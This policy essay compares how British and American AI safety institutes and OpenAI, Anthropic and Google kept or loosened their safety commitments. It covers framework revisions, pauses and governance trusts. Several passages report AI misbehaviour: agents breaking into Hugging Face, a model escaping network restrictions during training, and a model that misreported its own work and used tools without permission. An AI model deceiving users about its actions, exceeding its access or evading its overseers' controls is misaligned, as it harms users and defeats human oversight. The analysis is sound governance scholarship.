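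Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicise the centre's judgements on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons, or soften its findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. These fears are hard to dismiss because one of the proposed managers had already helped to stop the centre's reports, and a director had apparently lost his job over his former employer.

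White House managers also leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that AI adviser David Sacks had left, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was leaving and that Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave. It also described a deepening conflict between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over AI. A centre closely tied to one of them could lose standing if he loses a policy dispute.

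Supporters of closer ties mostly want test results to reach decision-makers, while opponents are mostly concerned about who controls those results. An adviser such as Leung can tell a prime minister what the tests found without the prime minister's office managing the tests. Supporters could likewise get what they want without the White House deciding what the centre publishes.

### The bill to write the centre into law

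Congress has been considering whether to give the centre a legal basis. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, who had said the centre should be permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the amount Congress had allowed for 2026, and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

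Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million. The bill would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some members have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which may conflict with safety.

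Transformer argues that a law would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre and might help it attract talent. This is reasonable, since abolishing the centre would then take another Act, which many more people could block than could block a cabinet secretary's decision. But in 2026 officials kept the centre and told it to stop publishing, and a law that only established it would leave them free to do so again. A duty to publish, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would be more relevant to the norm that failed.

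The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), although Obernolte said Congress might combine it with others for a vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The unanimous committee vote suggests that either party could do so.

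A rival bill, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. If the bill passed, testing before release would have far stronger protection than Kelly obtained, but the office she built might not do the testing.

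### The four norms compared

| Norm | Britain at the start | Britain in late 2026 | United States at the start | United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary access | Continues, after the September dispute over access | Voluntary agreements with two developers | Agreements with five; other agencies build a classified process |
| Publication | Selected results | Selected results and technical guidance | Joint reports on American models | Mostly halted since June; a joint report on a Chinese model in July |
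| Distance from political offices | Inside a department; chair reported to the Prime Minister | Inside a department; chief technology officer also became the Prime Minister's adviser in 2025 | Inside NIST; director came from the White House staff | Inside NIST; White House officials reportedly help manage it |
| Scope of risks | Misuse, harm to society including bias, safeguards, loss of control | Bias dropped; crime added; loss of control kept | National security, public safety and individual rights | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, plus Chinese models |

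### Why the two institutes diverged

The departure of the first directors explains little. The American centre kept publishing for about 16 months after Kelly left, and it stopped on instructions from outside. The British institute published before and after Ilott's move. Kelly's departure may still have mattered indirectly, because Fall had been director for less than two months when the order came. A director who had served for several years might have argued against the order more effectively or resigned in protest, but this is only a guess, since the centre had no such director by then.

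A change of government better explains the new names and narrower scope. Both countries changed their ruling party, and each new government renamed its institute and narrowed its scope within eight months of taking office. A change of government is a weaker explanation for the halt in publication. The theory of coalition drift predicts the sharpest changes soon after a transfer of power, but the Trump administration had been in office for more than 16 months before the halt and had widened testing only weeks earlier. The arrival of Mythos seems to have changed what officials wanted, and by then nothing prevented them from changing the centre's practice to match.

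The British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, mainly because it leaves out a government loan that raises the centre's $10 million to about $15 million this year. A larger team can test more thoroughly, which may be why OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. But a lack of money does not explain an order to stop publishing, since a report costs little once the test is finished and the centre had published on $10 million before.

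Staff who stayed probably helped to preserve the testing. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before he joined Kelly's institute, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was testing models as it always had. Experienced staff can keep up a method through three changes of leader in four months, but they cannot publish a report on a government website if their superiors forbid it. If the three officials do move to the White House, the centre may lose some of that continuity too.

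Dependence on foreign developers explains Britain's trouble in September but not the American halt, because the United States has leading developers of its own. That dependence may even have encouraged the British to publish. Britain has to persuade foreign companies and governments that its institute is worth working with, and Kendall could point to the interest that the Mythos evaluation had attracted. American officials can get information from domestic companies regardless of their testers' reputation. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

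The explanation that best fits the dates is that people above the British institute wanted it to publish, while those above the American centre did not. British ministers have cited the institute's findings in speeches and press releases, and have paid for more of them. As far as outsiders know, they have not told Beaumont's staff to withhold a finding they disliked. The British institute has no more legal right to publish than the American centre had in June.

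## How developers' safety documents changed from version to version

The American testers stopped publishing because officials above them told them to. At an AI developer, the testers often answer to the founders who adopted the rules. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic, so their companies' safety documents show what happens to founding norms when the most senior founders stay.

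METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the parts that many of these documents share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for updating the policy.

### From a charter to a scorecard

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced that one does. Neither version of its later safety framework repeats the promise.

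OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) replaced statements of good intentions with risk scores. From December 2023, staff were to rate each model, both without and with safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

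Suppose a model could help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen, which OpenAI rates as high risk. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and tests it again. If it then gives only medium-risk help, OpenAI may release it.

The 2023 text also gave specific people and groups regular duties. A Preparedness team would repeat the tests whenever a model's effective compute, its computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had more than doubled. The team would report every month to management and the board. Independent outsiders would audit the scores, and staff would rehearse emergencies at least once a year. A Safety Advisory Group would recommend what to do, the chief executive would decide, and the board could overrule him. But even in this first version, management could act without waiting for the advisory group.

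### The April 2025 revision

The first changes came after 16 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium ratings. A model with "High" capability could now go on sale once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

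Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier refusal to release anything above medium risk. This overstates the change, because the old limit also applied after safeguards. OpenAI mainly changed how it would judge those safeguards. It called rerunning the capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed", and it had a point, since a model that refuses every test question may still help someone who finds a way around the refusals. But a test score gives staff definite evidence to cite to an impatient executive, while the word "sufficiently" leaves much more to the judgement of whoever is chief executive.

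*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes the new text as "clearly better but underspecified". It argues that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how certain OpenAI must be about its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a new clause that let the company lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, publicly admit the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the rival's. For example, if safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 after a rival released a model at 3, provided it met the other conditions. The document presents the clause as a response to changes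 in the industry, but the clause also lets the least careful developer help set the minimum safeguards for everyone.

OpenAI weakened several of its 2023 commitments. It had committed to outside audits without conditions, but would now have them done when it thought a model warranted them and found them feasible. It gave continuous testing priority over the yearly drills. It no longer promised the board monthly reports, or documents the board had not asked for. OpenAI explained the change to the drills in its change log, but not the change to the audits. It removed persuasion altogether, arguing that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society.

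OpenAI lowered one threshold for Critical and raised another. In 2023 a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without help. The 2025 standard was "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model would reach sooner. In 2023 a model was also Critical if it could do AI research by itself, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed. In 2025 it had to be a superhuman research scientist, or to speed up progress fivefold for several months, which nobody could confirm until those months had passed. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself from the Critical definition to a list of topics for research.

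Some of the new text was stricter. OpenAI now required protection against models that misbehave on their own, including during large-scale use inside the company. For a model at the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework now covered only named and measurable dangers. Under the 2023 version, the Preparedness team had to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

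### Who had left OpenAI by then

Altman was OpenAI's chief executive when both versions came out. The board had dismissed him in November 2023, and he had been back for less than a month when the first was released. Most of the people who ran the company's safety work left their posts between the two versions.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team they had led, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Aleksander Madry, the first head of preparedness, moved to other work in July. John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage, who advised on whether the company was ready for more powerful AI, left in October, and his team broke up. Lilian Weng, a vice-president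 for safety, left in November.

In 2023 OpenAI told the Preparedness team to consult Superalignment, a team that lasted only five more months. The 2025 text assigns duties to neither team by name. It gives the work to unnamed safety leaders and to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive or his delegate appoints.

This sequence fits the view that norms weaken when the people who upheld them leave, but the revision also made some rules stricter, and OpenAI had another reason to revise them. It published the revision just before releasing its o3 model and wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a real risk of severe harm. Two months later, it was preparing for models to reach the High threshold in biology. The original staff would also have had to revise the rules around that time.

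In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and then the company's denial. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

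Despite the denial, both accounts describe senior specialists in separate areas. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. As Constantin argued, the arrangement left no single team with the whole picture, although Jain might have it. Under the 2023 framework, it would have been easy to settle whether the team still existed, because the document listed the team's tasks, including a monthly report. The 2025 text allowed OpenAI to divide the work however it liked.

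### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Until 2026, nobody could tell whether OpenAI would follow its framework's rule on Critical models, because it had never had such a model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

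OpenAI had also been holding back other work since the Hugging Face attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements.

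OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release. This was 25 days after it first suspected that the model was Critical.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule depends on how strictly one reads it. The 2025 framework set security standards for High models but not for Critical ones, and it required a halt until the Critical standards existed. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, and continued some training and evaluation of Astra. In its defence, it had not yet formally rated the model Critical, and it was writing the missing standards while the work was paused. But OpenAI wrote the standards and decided that it had met them while it had a commercial interest in selling Astra.

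OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition, word for word. On 5 November it used the Critical rating again for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. It released that model to a small group of vetted customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new practices, including written safety cases, a review before a model moves to the next stage, and no live internet access during frontier training. No third version of the framework had appeared by early December.

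The written rules played an even smaller part in the other stops. On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 2025 framework called only for a review of safeguards that appeared not to be working in a case like this.

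Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. The framework restricts models that could cause thousands of deaths or enormous damage, and most lies about an unfinished task do far less harm than that.

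In 2026, OpenAI's practice became stricter than its written policy, under the same chief executive who had approved the looser 2025 version. This is good evidence that a company can still act on the norm of stopping when safeguards are not ready, but weaker evidence of how much it would give up to do so. The stops of known length lasted two weeks or less, though the largest run waited longer. Altman also described the GPT-6.1 decision as "normal course", because the model would not have been good for users. A company doesn't need a safety norm to withhold a product its customers would dislike. A harder test would be whether it withheld a model that customers wanted but testers considered unsafe.

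OpenAI also faced outside pressure. In November California sued it, and according to ITPro the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pauses had hurt it competitively and that it had made them without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. OpenAI now wants shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

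### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the more useful comparison, because Amodei and his co-founders still ran the company when it dropped its best-known rule.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels based on those of biological laboratories. If its models became too capable for the protections it had ready, Anthropic would pause training more powerful ones until its protections were sufficient. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe, and Anthropic would then have to consult governments.

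Anthropic made its policy more flexible well before 2026. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals six months later, in a document that credits Anthropic's policy as the model for some of its reporting. Version 2.0 also allowed six months of improvements to a model, rather than three, to build up between full rounds of testing. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval would have made staff run tests frequently when they should have been improving the tests.

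In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the third safety level, which no longer required the company to stop theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle its models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that level. Anthropic still had to introduce many new protections, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just before it has to meet it.

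Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy followed in February 2026. The company would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the danger of catastrophe was serious. It replaced its old promise with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints about the company in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop".

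One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was below a danger threshold. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone, and that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone.

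Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a pause by one developer might achieve little if three others trained the same kind of model a month later. But a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when the company would rather continue, and the new condition lets the company do so. If three developers are within two months of one another and each promises to pause only when it is well ahead, none of them will pause, even if all three think the danger is serious.

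Amodei replied to Calvin with his own list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos, supporting export controls on chips and clashing with the American defence department. thezvi accepted that these decisions had been expensive. They show that Amodei will sometimes put safety or principle ahead of revenue, but not what his successor would do. A written commitment is supposed to make that more predictable.

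At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, although its policy no longer obviously required it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By that description, Anthropic may not have had a significant lead, in which case it delayed without meeting the condition it had set for itself in February.

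Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Anthropic's record in 2026 fits that claim. The company weakened the written norm, then acted on the norm's purpose nine months later, and the same founder, Amodei, was in charge both times. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do without him.

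Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written item, cites a Financial Times report that the company put part of the policy into effect in November, shortly before its planned IPO.

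Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, set in February with a deadline of January 2027, was to develop an internal method for breaking Anthropic's own safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October. An archive like this makes it harder to change goals quietly, though a company can still set goals it expects to reach.

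### Google's weapons pledge

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018, when thousands of employees were protesting against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. The principles listed uses for which Google would not design or deploy AI, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms, but they allowed other military work.

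On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, including its ban on building weapons. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These commitments rule out far less than the ban did. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

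Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their executive posts in 2019, but two people closely associated with the norm still presided over its removal. Pichai had issued the pledge, and Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

Google has mostly expanded its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, in May 2024, listed dangerous levels of capability in biology, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research. Google published the second on the same day that it dropped the weapons pledge. This version added detail on security and on models that might deceive their developers, but Google also warned in it that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers adopted similar ones. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed five months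 earlier.

In May 2026, OpenAI took up manipulation again, listing harmful manipulation among the risks covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion text for its new legal duties (OpenAI 2026). The framework explains that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the document it accompanies. This layering gives OpenAI one set of rules for regulators and another for itself.

### When the clauses changed

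| Clause changed | Date | In charge | Stated reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: interval between full tests | October 2024 | Amodei | Leaves time for better tests | Looser |
| Google: no AI for weapons | February 2025 | Pichai | Global competition; democracies should lead | Looser and vaguer |
| OpenAI: release limit based on a score | April 2025 | Altman | Retesting safeguarded models was flawed | Vaguer |
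| OpenAI: safeguards may fall if a rival's are weaker | April 2025 | Altman | Rivals may raise the overall risk | Looser, with conditions |
| OpenAI: persuasion as a tracked risk | April 2025 | Altman | Does not fit the definition of severe harm | Looser |
| OpenAI: outside audits | April 2025 | Altman | None in the change log | Looser |
| OpenAI: protection against misbehaving models | April 2025 | Altman | Models act more independently | Tighter |
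| Google: harmful manipulation as a tracked risk | September 2025 | Pichai and Hassabis | Models may become able to change beliefs and behaviour | Tighter |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | February 2026 | Amodei | Stopping alone would not make the world safer | Looser |
| OpenAI: whole framework | Rewrite announced August 2026 | Altman | Models are reaching the old thresholds | Unfinished |

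Every change in the table happened under someone who had helped set the company's first norms. The departures at OpenAI may have made the 2025 revision easier, since fewer people were left to object. But Anthropic gave up its pause commitment under its founders, so such a change does not require founders to leave.

Competition explains these changes better than turnover in leadership does, at least for the most burdensome rules. Anthropic's pause commitment, Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's clause on rivals all became weaker, and each company cited what others were doing. These explanations are not neutral evidence, because blaming rivals sounds better than citing revenue. Still, whoever runs it, a company would find these rules the hardest to keep alone.

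Developers also changed their documents when a model was near a threshold. OpenAI revised its framework two months before preparing for High capability in biology, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. But developers release new models every few months and watch several thresholds, so a revision on almost any date would come when some model was near one. An approaching threshold can also be a good reason to revise a rule, since people find its flaws when they try to use it.

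In 2026, developers tightened their safety documents mostly after accidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's claim that its changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack. Given the dates, though, they probably would not have come so quickly without it. Nuclear regulation changed in much the same way after Three Mile Island.

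### Practice behind the text

Comparing versions of OpenAI's safety framework would have given a poor picture of the company's practices just before the Hugging Face attack. The 2025 version called for protection against misbehavior by models with High cyber capability when the company used them widely internally, yet OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and readers of the framework could not have known that this left out the evaluation during which the model escaped.

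A developer can also spend less time on tests, or publish safety documentation later, without changing its framework. In April 2025, the month of the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had once taken months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later.

A public pledge can weaken before it becomes a rule. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements that gave four organisations a good deal of access, but thezvi judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this access fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

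The agreements may still make practice easier to check. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The team will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine safeguards while being used inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

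## Legal and corporate devices meant to bind successors

Apollo's staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and a later chief executive could decide not to invite them back. Founders who want a norm to last longer have written it into laws, trusts, company charters and agreements with state officials. How well each binds a successor depends on who can change it, what vote and notice a change requires, and who can sue over a breach.

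### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors. Anthropic's founders wanted most of their directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five trustees and holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

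Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' profits. According to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this legal form was not enough, because stockholders would normally still be the only people who could elect, remove or sue directors. A director who put the public first would therefore risk losing her seat.

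Anthropic describes its trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic said existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Its 2023 text mentioned only a vote of the trustees, and outsiders cannot tell how much influence the consultation gives the company. The membership has already changed a good deal. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, left for the American AI institute, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, has since become a trustee.

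NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it and wait for them to vote. The 2023 text also entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but not to block them.

An empty seat can weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven-seat board as it stood in early October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Stockholders had filled three seats, two of them with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. The trust had the right to fill the other four, a majority, but had filled only three. If the two groups disagreed, the vote would split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break the tie.

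### Who can change the trust

Anthropic's founders admitted in 2023 that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust was an experiment and that few people get such a structure right the first time. They expected most changes to need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But they included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power over the board.

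The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* highlights their statements that the failsafe exists to protect stockholders against the trustees, and that those entitled to enforce the trust are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, are not among those entitled to enforce it.

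The size of the required supermajority is hard to establish. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found voting thresholds in an earlier version of the company's charter, but all of its author's concerns remained. By October 2026 the charter had no clause letting stockholders override the trust, and it allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. loops infers that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

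Outsiders can't estimate how secure the trust is because the vote needed to end it is secret. Two investors who held 20% of the votes between them, for example, could block an attempt to end it if the threshold were 90%, but not if it were 67%.

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in a sale that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Selling shares to the public normally exposes founders to investors who want higher profits. Anthropic's founders prepared by giving themselves a new kind of share.

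Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, creates a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so four people can outvote every other stockholder on those matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each "continuing founder" has one vote. If two founders left and the same rule applied, three people could control the share.

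This protects Anthropic's norms from outside investors much better than the trust did alone, but it does little to protect them from the founders. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote through another special class of stock, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That may favour employees who care about the company's mission, but they still work for the founders.

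In February 2026, with the trust in place, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The trust did not prevent the change, whether or not the trustees agreed with it.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders also planned for their own departure. On thezvi's reading, the Class F share will eventually expire, and the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This is unusual because the founders' exit would strengthen the body they created to carry on their purpose, whereas most norms in AI oversight lose a defender when a founder leaves.

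How the trustees would use that power is uncertain. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the choice of an economist and a legal scholar fits that description. Such trustees might insist on honest accounts and a competent chief executive but accept the company's own view of when a model is safe enough. The trust's wording and practice would then persist, but its purpose would depend on whom the trustees had chosen as successors.

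### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could say no at Anthropic if safety and profit conflicted, and compares the company with OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

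The board lost even though nobody changed a rule. Much of a company's value depends on employees who can resign and investors who can withhold money, so directors who dismiss a popular leader may find that they control very little. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they tried to remove a chief executive whose staff supported him, and they might lose even with a sound legal position.

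The board's reputation for having once dismissed a chief executive seems unlikely to make later ones much more careful, because the directors lost their seats and the chief executive kept his position.

### The foundation and its committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that had controlled it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through another special class of stock, Class N. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for undertakings that OpenAI gave to both.

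Under the public memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

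The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and receives all the information the board regularly gets.

The protections differ in strength when one asks how a successor could remove them.

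- The foundation's right to appoint directors: the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to end it. The same notice applies to a change of control, a change of mission or a move of headquarters out of the state.
- The committee's power to stop a release: this comes from a resolution that the foundation's board passed in September 2024. The foundation promised "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority, with no number of days.
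- The Class N stock itself: the foundation's board decides whether ever to give it up, and most of the protections last only while the foundation holds it.
- The memorandum: it ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing. A court in San Francisco settles disputes.

Notice gives the attorney general three weeks to study a proposal, with experts at the foundation's expense, and to sue if he thinks it unlawful, but it gives him no veto. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over the conditions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 shows that the office is willing to challenge the company. But the attorney general is elected, and a successor who wanted to attract AI companies to California could decline to act on the notices.

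The foundation's independence is the weaker part of the arrangement. Under the memorandum, at least two directors, including the chair of the safety committee, must serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the same minimum. The others may sit on both boards, so most of the foundation's directors can also be directors of the company they oversee. OpenAI agreed to train those who serve on both every year in keeping their two sets of duties separate, a modest safeguard.

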